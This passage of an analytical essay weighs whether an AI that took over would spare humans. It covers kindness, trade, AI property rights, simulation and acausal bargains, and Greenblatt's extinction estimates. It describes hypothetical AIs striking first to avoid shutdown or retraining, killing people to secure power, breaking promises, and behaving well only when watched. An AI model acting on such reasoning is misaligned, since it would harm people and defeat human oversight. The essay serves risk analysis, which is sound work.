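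Yudkowsky and Soares put the worry more briefly in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, where they say that an AI might not stay kind as it changes itself. This is in tension with the idea that agents protect their goals, which much of the case for power-seeking depends on. If agents do protect their goals, a slightly kind AI should refuse to become something that cares less about people. One commenter on *niceness is unnatural* similarly argues that an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid changes that it can see would destroy that value. He concedes that the value must first be well enough established, which is probably difficult to achieve. A faint preference, one among hundreds in a mind that is still young and confused, may not be protected in this way.

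In September 2024, after Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight had revived the argument, a LessWrong contributor collected the exchange and asked for new arguments. One answer was that if AIs compete for resources and build their own successors, those that spend nothing on humans should gradually crowd out the rest through natural selection.

If one line of AIs loses a share s of its growth in each generation by being kind, its numbers relative to an otherwise identical rival line fall by half after about 0.7 ÷ s generations. That is about 700,000 generations for a millionth and 700 billion for a trillionth. Selection this weak would take far too long to matter, unless AIs were in a race so close that sparing people meant losing it, or they deleted every value that didn't help them win. An AI could also, as another contributor pointed out, compete as hard as any rival until its position was safe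 and then devote its trillionth to kindness, but this would help only people who were still alive by then.

Somebody else suggested that accounting for humans would take too much computation. Every plan that has to allow for them is harder to compute, just as a double pendulum is harder to predict than a single one, and an AI might lose more by working out how much sunlight to spare than by sparing it. This could be a real obstacle if people were involved in everything the AI did, but it seems unlikely to be one if the AI put them in a single place and planned around it.

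The most troubling reply to Christiano's argument is based on how humans have treated animals. People spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but vastly more on raising and killing them for food. They have also wiped out many species that some people cared about. The argument survives the example of meat, because it covers only cases where killing gains almost nothing, and people gain much more than that from meat. Extinctions are a harder case, because a little concern spread across a civilisation doesn't help unless somebody acts on it in time. People might have saved some of those species for very little money, but nobody who had the money cared enough to do it.

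### What models can tell us

Several people in the 2024 discussion thought that Christiano and Soares had argued too much about minds in general. They thought the first AGIs would probably be language models, or something else that learned a lot from human writing. One of them said that ten years earlier, people at MIRI and on LessWrong had mostly assumed that AGI would come from reinforcement learning and so would not inherit any human kindness.

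Human writing contains every sort of character, and after its first training a model can imitate Stalin as well as the Buddha. Companies then train it to be helpful and harmless, which pushes it towards the better characters. A sceptic in the same discussion denied that this tells us much, because a model can produce kind sentences without having any preference for kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that humans may be unusual in coming to care about whatever is around them, perhaps because of peer pressure and a tribal past. An AI that did absorb values from human writing might care about hell as much as heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people speak well of, which is what training for helpfulness is meant to do.

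If the Anthropic models that graded leniently were trying to spare a transcript's author from punishment, they gave weight to someone else's interests without being asked. That is roughly what Christiano means by kindness, in an amount far above a trillionth. But GPT-4o became hostile to humans after it was trained on insecure code, which suggests that a little narrow training can override whatever care a model has acquired.

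In a better experiment, researchers could put a model in charge of a simulated world of weaker creatures that can say what they want, give the model an unrelated job, and see whether it uses any resources to help them. To test the improved-copy objection, they could let the model redesign the creatures and see whether it asks them first. They could then train the model for a long time on tasks where sparing the creatures loses points, as Christiano's concession suggests, and test it again.

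If a model still gave them 1 per cent of its budget, that would be ten billion times the kindness his argument requires. A result of zero would be much weaker evidence than it seemed, because no experiment of this kind could distinguish a trillionth from zero. A capable model might also be generous only because something in the test suggested that it was being watched. Researchers have had the same problem in testing for deception.

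## Could trade keep humans alive?

An AI that didn't care about people might still let them live if they had something to trade. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Some people conclude that humans will always be worth keeping as trading partners. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts the principle but denies that it would protect humans from a superintelligence.

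### Hotdogs and horses

Yudkowsky imagines two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. When they trade, Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work without trade | 26 | 50 |
| What it makes when they trade | 15 hotdogs, 60 buns | 45 hotdogs |
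| Hours of work with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both goods, but it still saves an hour by trading. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both gain if Sylvania trades its hotdogs for Freedonia's buns at two buns per hotdog.

The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will survive however little they earn. Suppose an AI can do a day of human work for ten cents' worth of electricity and hardware. Nobody would pay a person more than ten cents for that day, and the person still has to eat. Food might also cost more than it does now, because AIs would be bidding for the same land and energy. Dividing work by comparative advantage maximizes output, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to eat.

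This happened to horses. Cars did not make them worse at pulling carts, and there must still have been jobs that horses did less badly than others. But most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them, and, as Yudkowsky says, nothing in economics guaranteed that they wouldn't be sent to the glue factory. According to Our World in Data, the world has about 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has about 90 per cent fewer.

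Unlike horses, people own land and shares, and could live on the income even if their work were worthless, but only if AIs respected their ownership. The hotdog example compares trading with living separately, and leaves out what Freedonia could gain by conquering Sylvania. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the inhabitants' land. Critics of this example point out that the two sides traded extensively, mainly in furs and deerskins, and that Massachusetts at times accepted Native American shell beads as legal currency. But the settlers also took land, so trade was not enough to protect the people they traded with.

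Humans could keep Earth's sunlight through trade only if they produced more with it than a superintelligence could. All human bodies together run on about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If an AI could do one person's work on as much power as a human body uses, that sunlight could run about 200,000 such AIs for every human alive. Yudkowsky compares hoping to buy the sunlight to hoping to sell Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might value the biscuit at more than $77, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

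Soares gives a further reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful, and he expects fewer cows once laboratories can grow good meat. A sufficiently capable AI could similarly turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that doesn't have to be paid. The argument is strong for an AI with nearly perfect control of matter, but an AI without that control would be in the farmer's position and might need its human workers for years.

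### Peace among AIs of limited power

Trade is more likely to protect people while no AI is strong enough to take whatever it wants. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued in online debates that agents with different goals usually do better under a stable system of laws than by fighting. Trying to seize the world is risky, and a very capable AI could get rich legally. He accepts that human labour may become almost worthless, but thinks human weakness also gives AIs less reason to attack, just as Jeff Bezos does not need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his power.

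Barnett expects people to live on investments and pensions, as many old people do now. Younger people could take the property of everyone over 80, but they would then have to worry that theirs would be next. AIs also become obsolete when newer models replace them, so they might support laws that protect the obsolete. *The case for AI property rights* relies on the same fear. It adds that if AIs owned their wages, companies would have a commercial reason to solve alignment, because they would need to persuade their AIs to pay back the cost of training and running them.

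The comparison with old people is weaker than it looks, because young people expect to be old one day and most of them love somebody who already is, while no AI will ever turn into a human. AIs could agree to respect one another's property while still taking everything humans own. Some human societies had similar rules, under which courts enforced contracts between slaveholders but allowed slaves to own nothing. Barnett's argument still has some force, because an ageing AI might worry that the next rule would exclude old AIs too, but it has less if all the AIs regard humans as an obvious exception.

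Whether AIs would gain from a war also depends on how much humans own. If a war would destroy 10 per cent of what the AIs have, and humans own property worth 1 per cent of it, the AIs lose by attacking. People might therefore be safest with a small share of a very large economy, which could still make them far richer than they are today. But as AIs get stronger, they lose less by fighting. They would suffer the losses of a war only once and keep the gains permanently, so an AI that could win with almost no losses might attack even for a tiny share.

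Barnett's opponents in one of these debates replied that AIs could cooperate to disempower humans and then divide the resources among themselves. He doubts that all AIs would unite against all humans, since they would have different goals and could disagree with each other. But he also fears wars between AIs with robot armies, which could kill a great many people whether or not anyone intended to.

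### Contracts instead of a first strike

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want to use the law to make peace between humans and AIs more attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with ours. Under present law, such an AI is the property of the company that made it, and that company has good reason to switch off or retrain any model that pursues its own goals. An AI that expects this has good reason to strike first. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs.

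| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks too. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any other payoffs ranked in the same order would lead to the same result.

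A promise not to attack would not solve the problem, because if either side broke it, the other would not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs a legal right not to be switched off would be enough. Humans could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable, and most of what AIs gained from it, humans would lose. They propose giving AIs three other rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People could then, for example, pay an AI in computing time for a new cancer drug. Both sides would lose the gains from many such deals if they went to war.

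In the table, each side gains 2,000 more from a surprise attack than from peace, so future trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to make peace the better choice. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be worth far more. But a side that expects the other to attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade can therefore make peace the best outcome for both sides, but peace also requires each side to believe that the other sees it that way.

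The rights would also give AIs something to lose. An AI with savings has reason to fear a fine, while one that expects to be switched off anyway has little. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that legal rights would give AIs less reason to deceive people.

Trade requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein hope that AIs will be so busy with valuable work that they hire people for the rest. In *AI rights for human safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, a reader asks whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A reply defending the proposal mentions cost disease, in which work that machines cannot speed up takes a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. That would help people who did work that AIs could not do or that buyers wanted a human to do. It would not help much if AIs could do the work and were cheap to copy,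 because a busy AI could start another copy instead of hiring a person.

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, by which they mean a wide range around human ability. They accept that a much stronger AI might have no need of people and no reason to fear them, so they do not contradict Yudkowsky about superintelligence. They also treat all AIs as a single player, so their model cannot be used to predict whether several AIs would honour contracts with each other while breaking their contracts with humans.

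In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it for breaking a promise, and they see no reason to expect it to have anything like a human sense of honour. Salib and Goldstein's doubt about human promises to AIs also applies to AI promises to humans, because a promise becomes less reliable as the side that made it gets stronger. Trade might keep the peace only while people could seriously harm AIs or supply something the AIs needed. Several years of peace would give people valuable time to work on alignment, but an intelligence explosion might allow no more than a few weeks, which would be of little use.

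### Selling humanity to aliens

Someone else might trade with the AI to save humanity. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls it plausible that an AI would record the contents of human brains and sell the recordings to aliens. The AI would still kill everyone, but perhaps millions of years later its space probes would meet another civilisation. If those aliens felt sorry for species killed by their own machines, they might offer the AI some matter or energy for the recordings, and then bring the people back.

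This works only if aliens are within reach, if they want humans more than the other things they could buy, and if the AI foresees this in time to make the recordings. The AI wouldn't have to be very confident of a sale, because storing the recordings would take almost none of its resources. But the aliens might want humans for purposes that humans would hate. And the AI would have a reason to keep people alive only if the aliens would pay more for a living population than for recordings.

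Soares doesn't think he needs to mention this possibility whenever he warns that AI will kill everyone. He points out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife, yet they warn their friends about deadly dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

### A test the AI can't rule out

An AI might also spare people because it suspected that someone was testing it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and proposes a detailed version.

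1. A civilisation like ours solves alignment and settles a large part of the universe.
2. It runs many simulations of worlds that are about to build AGI. They are so realistic that a young AI cannot tell them from the real world.
3. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches what it does. If the AI leaves people free and alters itself so that it will never harm them, it gets ten real planets.
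4. If the AI harms people, or first tries to find out whether its world is real, it gets at most a computer to run on.
5. An AI that has taken over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is in one of these tests, so it spares people in case it is.

Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible. If its world is real, it gives up one planet by sparing people, and if its world is a test, it gains ten. With a probability p that the world is a test, sparing people pays if

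10p > 1 − p

which means that p must be greater than one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The AI has to make its promise while it is still young, because it might later become clever enough to see through a simulation. By then it would already have made itself unable to break the promise.

Matolcsi accepts that the AI might lose more than one planet, because sparing people could delay its expansion into space. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves permanently out of reach each year. If aliens are expanding towards us, he thinks a year's delay might lose up to one part in 100 million. The simulators would then have to offer more than ten planets, though that would still be a tiny fraction of what they owned.

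Soares had criticised weaker versions of this idea in an earlier essay on decision theory. He argued that an AI that wants paperclips will make a bargain only if it expects to end up with more paperclips, however good it is at cooperating. If it gave humans half the universe in return for a promised 1 per cent of the whole, it would end up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything. He also doubted that people could fool a superintelligence with a simulation, since it could recognise the real world by, for example, the amount of computing power available.

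Matolcsi agrees with both points but thinks his version avoids them. His simulators would trade from a universe in which humans had already won, they would offer ten planets for one, and they would be far more advanced than we are.

Soares's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if the AI is in a simulation, it has no particular reason to think that the simulators reward kindness. They might reward it for achieving its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a species like ours would be among the most likely to simulate this moment in history. He also promised to pay for such simulations if he lived to see a good future, partly to give a future AI evidence that people would do this.

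One commenter doubted that such a promise means much. An adult who promised himself as a child to spend any future fortune on comic books would probably not do it. But the AI couldn't be sure that people would break their promise. Another commenter suggested that the AI might put the chance of them keeping it at 50 per cent, so an offer of ten planets would still be worth five.

A misaligned AI that had conquered its own universe could also run simulations to reassure younger AIs that killing people was safe. Matolcsi answers that this AI could easily run them, but would also have to offer more than the humans' reward. People who want to save a world might offer more for it than it is worth in paperclips. This answer is reasonable, but the young AI would have to guess who was simulating it and what they wanted, and nobody knows what it would guess.

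### Payment in another universe

Matolcsi thinks his proposal is basically a form of acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict one another's choices. For example, two copies of a program might be in separate rooms, each able to do the other a large favour at little loss to itself. Neither can affect what the other does, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as it does, so it can expect a favour only if it does one itself.

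In the version that might save humanity, an AI that has defeated humans trades with a civilisation that solved alignment in another universe. That universe might be another branch of our own, since on one interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch. The civilisation works out which AIs would spare people in return for paperclips, and makes paperclips only for those AIs. An AI that expects this spares its humans, although it will never see the paperclips.

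The AI therefore has to care about paperclips it can never reach, and to reason as the programs in the two rooms do. An AI that considered only the effects of its own actions would refuse, but it might still accept the simulation deal, because if it is in a test, its good behaviour would cause the simulators to give it planets.

The civilisations that solved alignment also need to be rich enough to pay. Let w be the share of worlds in which humans win, and c the share of its resources that an AI loses by sparing people. If all the worlds are equally large, the winners must pay at least this share of what they own:

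c × (1 − w) ÷ w

The table uses Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, so c is one in 100 million.

| Share of worlds in which humans win | Share of their resources they must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 per cent |
| 1 in a billion | ten times all they have |

Soares thinks w may be far too small. A 20 per cent chance that humanity will solve alignment may reflect uncertainty about whether alignment is so hard that nearly every branch starting from today fails, or easy enough that nearly every branch succeeds. It doesn't imply that 20 per cent of those branches succeed. If a misaligned AI has already won, nearly every branch may well have failed. In Soares's example, humanity could have succeeded only if 75 coin tosses had all gone its way. That would happen in about one branch in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could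 hardly buy a single star with everything they owned.

Branches that separated from ours long ago might have done better. But people there would have many other doomed worlds to save, and less reason to choose ours. They would also compete with other buyers, such as an AI elsewhere that offered planets full of paperclips in return for planets full of staples. Or they might prefer to spend their resources on themselves.

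Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt replied that chance has much more influence than in Soares's example, because it determines who is born and who falls ill. If the world is even one part in ten billion safer because Soares exists, then a little luck in who was born can change the outcome in far more than one branch in 4 × 10²². If luck made as little difference as he suggested, Matolcsi said, Soares would do more good by fighting malaria. Soares answered that he works for the sake of worlds where effort still matters. He also agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely have been enough if they had started 50 years ago.

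Even so, survivors in one branch in ten billion could not compensate an AI for a year's delay at Matolcsi's upper estimate. By Ord's estimate, a month's delay would lose an AI one part in 60 billion of its resources if there were no competing aliens. If sparing people took only that much, the survivors would have to give up about 17 per cent of everything they owned, which is possible but a lot to ask of people who are already safe.

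Soares later conceded part of the argument. While he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet to settle the dispute, Matolcsi persuaded him that rescuers wouldn't have to guess exactly which AI had killed us. They could watch their own part of the universe for a young species about to build a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their test case. Soares accepted that an AI should take such a deal if it couldn't tell whether it was the one being observed. He also withdrew his suggestion that such an agreement would lead hardly any aliens to buy doomed species. But he still thinks it is clearer to describe the arrangement as a sale to local aliens, and he expects the results to be strange rather than pleasant.

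Matolcsi calls his argument a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80 per cent. The argument has too many doubtful steps to support a particular number. But an AI would lose so little by sparing people that even a modest chance of getting something in return might persuade it, and Soares's concession makes it harder to call that chance negligible.

The deal would protect people much less during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each person killed, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI competing for the whole universe. He thinks it wouldn't drop nuclear bombs on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might drop them on the United States if that helped it win.

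## How many people would die if AI took over?

Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die, with about a 25 per cent chance that nobody would survive. He explained his reasoning on Redwood Research's blog in 2025.

These numbers are judgements, because nobody has data on how often an AI takeover would kill people. Greenblatt himself calls the notes "pretty low-effort". But he gives a number for nearly every step, so anyone who disagrees can substitute their own and see how much the answer changes.

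### What the figures mean

All of Greenblatt's figures assume that a takeover has happened. The chance that AIs will take over and kill everyone is therefore his figure for extinction multiplied by the chance of a takeover.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports an estimate by Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Combined with Greenblatt's figures, his estimate implies a 2.5 per cent chance of a takeover next year that leads to extinction, and about 400 million expected deaths from a takeover next year.

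Greenblatt uses "death" more broadly than most people do. He would count everyone as dead if an AI rewired their brains so that they approved of it, because they would have become very different people without agreeing to it. He would also count people as dead if an AI uploaded them (scanned their brains and ran them as software), unless they agreed or would accept it after thinking it over. By "extinction" he means that every human is dead in this broad sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He would not count it as extinction if people made an informed choice to end the species.

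### Three ways to die

Greenblatt thinks the AIs might kill people to win or keep power, or because they wanted people dead or changed beyond recognition. People might also die because the AIs' industry made Earth unlivable, and this contributes most to his estimate of extinction risk.

He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. He lowers this to 15 per cent because some AIs might have a much stronger motive. The chance that a motive exists and is sufficient is therefore

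0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

He adds a little more because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain the 15 per cent, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, and he expects everyone to die in that case.

The possibility that an AI would want to harm people adds about a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Humans appear everywhere in an AI's training, so it might acquire odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks these preferences are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on them would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive.

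The takeover itself adds about 5 per cent. If industry doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, though it could kill almost nobody or most people. Weaker AIs would probably kill more, because they would have fewer other ways to make sure of winning, and failed attempts could add to the deaths. But an AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a while.

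The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. Simple addition counts some cases twice, since two causes could each be enough to kill everyone. If the causes are independent, the total is about 22 per cent. In the 75 per cent of cases with survivors, he estimates that 35 per cent of people die, so the expected share of humanity killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

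### The guess that matters most

Let m be the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Suppose that everyone dies if they have none, and that even an insufficient motive saves somebody. Greenblatt's other figures then give

P(extinction | takeover) ≈ 1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95

where 0.96 and 0.95 are the chances of avoiding extinction from an active wish to harm and from the takeover itself. The table changes one of his guesses at a time.

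| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| Motive to spare people 95% likely | 13% | 45% |
| Motive to spare people 50% likely | 54% | 71% |
| Motive to spare people 12% likely | 89% | 93% |
| Takeover itself twice as likely to cause extinction | 27% | 53% |
| Active wish to harm twice as likely to cause extinction | 26% | 52% |
| Takeover kills half of humanity on average, not a quarter | 22% | 67% |

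The chance of extinction depends mostly on m, while the expected number of deaths also depends heavily on how violent the takeover is. For Yudkowsky's whole argument to be 90 per cent likely to hold, this step must be about 98 per cent likely, which requires m to be about 2 per cent.

Some people put m very low. A reader of the notes gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would have any of the motives Greenblatt describes. The reader put only 1 per cent on concern acquired in training, arguing that if developers had made an AI care about humans in a lasting way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a good reason to expect AIs that take over to be less kind than AIs in general. But an AI could care enough to give up a billionth of its resources and still want the rest, so a takeover is much stronger evidence against strong concern than against slight concern.

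In the comments on a copy of the Redwood Research post, another reader argued that trade has at most a 50 per cent chance of saving people from something like death, and kindness at most about 25 per cent. The reader's own estimates were much lower. If the two chances are independent, even these upper limits give an m of about 63 per cent and a 43 per cent chance of extinction.

Greenblatt replied that AIs were perhaps 35 per cent likely to care enough by themselves, and that trade was 75 per cent likely to give them enough reason. If the two are independent, m is 84 per cent, almost exactly his original figure, but he agreed that they are correlated. His 75 per cent figure also applies only if the AIs take acausal trade into account and nobody offers them more for doing something else with humans. If there were an even chance that both conditions held, m would fall to 59 per cent and the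 chance of extinction would rise to 46 per cent, nearly twice his estimate.

In the same reply he raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. If the 25 per cent refers to industry alone, as his original 15 per cent did, the total is about 32 per cent.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a slight motive. One commenter pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer that humanity live, but want one more galaxy even more. Greenblatt answered that he means a concern that would make an AI give up a small share of its resources however much it had. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even fairly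 utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. So someone could agree that AIs will probably like humans a little and still put m far below 85 per cent.

### War, weakness and impatience

In 2023, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that if AI took over, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of billions of deaths. Greenblatt's estimate that half of humanity would die is an average toll rather than a probability. A takeover that killed two billion people would count towards Christiano's 50 per cent, even though more than six billion people would still be alive.

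Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause of human deaths in a takeover. He also worries that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. Other AIs might be impatient, dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than the complete indifference Soares describes.

War and weakness explain mass death better than they explain extinction. An AI at war might let billions of people die because slowing down would risk defeat. Once the war ended, the winner would need another reason to kill any survivors.

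A commenter on Greenblatt's post thinks AIs would have a reason to kill people before they had won. An AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to do without people, it could release an engineered virus to remove the threat they posed. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill few people. He added that early mass killing would make the outcome less predictable and could provoke a stronger response, whereas a patient AI could keep gaining power. He also noted that in the scenario *AI 2027*, killing people at the end makes almost no difference to whether the AIs win.

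The comparison with coups is weak because, as the commenter said, people who stage coups usually need a population to rule. Greenblatt's point about patience is better, but it applies mainly to an AI that can safely wait. The most dangerous period would be one in which AIs could survive without humans but could not yet ignore them. Nobody knows whether there would be such a period or how long it would last.

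Another commenter expected an AI to start a nuclear war as a quick way to take over. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Such a war could greatly increase the number of deaths without making extinction much more likely.

Greenblatt's estimates have changed a lot. In 2023, also in the comments on Soares's essay, he gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs that had taken over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if they did, they would kill everyone. That implies a 33 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover. He later edited the comment, lowering the first figure to 20 per cent and giving a 40 per cent chance that more than half of people would die. If the two-thirds still applied, the chance of extinction would be about 13 per cent. By 2025 his figure was 25 per cent. He revised his estimates because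 he rethought the arguments, not because of new measurements, so the range from 13 to 33 per cent reflects his uncertainty better than any single figure.

### Alive in what sense?

If an AI killed 99 per cent of people, 83 million would remain. If it kept only a thousand people in a shelter, humanity would not be extinct, but practically everyone now alive would be dead. The chance of extinction is therefore a poor guide to your own chance of survival, which depends much more on the expected share of people killed.

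The definitions matter too. Suppose an AI let everyone live a normal lifespan but prevented them from having children. In 2023 Greenblatt said he would not count it as killing if people lived a normal lifespan and civilisation then ended. But by his 2025 definition this would be extinction, because everyone would be dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

People uploaded as software are harder to classify. One of the pessimistic commenters argued that an AI hoping to trade would prefer to store people this way, because it could sell the copies to more kinds of buyer and could rebuild their world later. It might also manoeuvre people into choosing between death, a plain life in a shelter and a far better life as software. Most would probably choose software, but the commenter doubted that this would be real consent.

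Greenblatt thinks it makes little difference to his numbers whether such uploads count as deaths, because housing people would delay an AI's expansion by about as long as scanning them, and the AI could later give them a whole star for a negligible share of its resources. He agrees that copies nobody ever runs are dead, but expects an AI to run them if it has any reason to.

Greenblatt is probably right about the resources, but the commenter's objection also concerns what buyers would want. Greenblatt attributes about 60 per cent of his case for a motive to trade and 40 per cent to the AIs' own concern. If most buyers would be satisfied with copies, much of that motive would lead AIs to preserve people's brain scans but not the people themselves. Some people might consider a scan good enough. Another commenter thought many religious people would rather die than live as software in an alien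 zoo.

Soares is less certain of extinction than the title of his book suggests. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that he was not arguing "with high confidence" that humanity won't get even a small future. He said people might end up in a computer built from an asteroid, in an alien zoo or, with luck, with a star of their own. He hadn't thought much about which was most likely, because he considered them all minor next to losing the rest of the universe. A commenter replied that the essay was supposed to argue against the idea that an AI would take everything else and leave us alone, and that life in an alien zoo is much the same outcome.

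Soares answered that he still saw no plausible future for humanity that didn't involve something he would call death. He imagined a fire consuming people's bodies, perhaps followed by an exotic afterlife, such as aliens restoring them. If an AI scanned everyone, destroyed their bodies and later ran the copies, Soares would say it had killed them, but Greenblatt might not if they were content with it afterwards. The two men would still disagree about how likely people are to survive in their own bodies, but that is a smaller disagreement than "everyone dies" against "probably not everyone".

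People could survive an AI takeover and still lose all control. In a November 2026 lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop the AIs as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Survivors might live comfortably or suffer terribly, and Greenblatt notes that some could be worse off than dead.

Loss of control may also be much more likely than extinction. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) estimated both from classes of events that an AI takeover or extinction might belong to. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the chance of extinction. These estimates are rough and depend on subjective choices about which events to include, so they are weak evidence, but they point in the same direction as Greenblatt's figures.

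### Does it matter whether everyone dies?

Greenblatt writes that people should usually act the same whether extinction after an AI takeover is 10 or 90 per cent likely, because even a takeover with survivors would leave humans powerless and probably make the future much worse. Christiano likewise considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

They are right about the most important decision, whether to try to prevent a takeover. If a takeover were 20 per cent likely and killed half of humanity on average, the expected toll would be about 800 million people. If it killed everyone, the toll would be about 1.7 billion. A government that wouldn't act to prevent 800 million expected deaths probably wouldn't act to prevent 1.7 billion.

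The difference matters more for other decisions. Greenblatt himself says measures that don't stop a takeover in the long run could still save people from failed attempts along the way. Saving them would achieve much less if everyone were going to die soon afterwards. The difference could also matter to someone with a fatal illness who hopes AI will find a cure. If that person cares only about living longer, a takeover that kills half of humanity is a much smaller reason to delay AI than one that kills everybody.

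Carl Shulman argues that honesty towards the public requires special care in checking the claim that people will almost certainly die, because that claim is an effective way to win their support. In his view, most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, whereas Soares cares mainly about the galaxies. Soares replied that most people would, on reflection, care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Even if he is right, they would still want to know how likely they are to be killed.

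Such estimates easily become more alarming as people repeat them. The subheading of Wells's article reads "AI will probably kill most of us" and attributes this to a top AI researcher. But in the opening remarks that Wells quotes, Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during an AI takeover or shortly afterwards. "Many" could mean far fewer than most, and his statement applied only if AIs took over.

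## Can anyone be more than 90 per cent sure of extinction?

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in. Critics reply that nobody can be so sure of a conclusion that depends on so many steps. Even if you are 90 per cent sure of each of the five steps, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent a step, it falls to 33 per cent. Someone can therefore find every step of Yudkowsky's argument likely and still expect humanity to survive.

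Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic but argue that people put the wrong numbers into it and overlook other ways disaster can happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joe Carlsmith, who first published it in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy.

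| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
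| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried pessimistic and optimistic inputs, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

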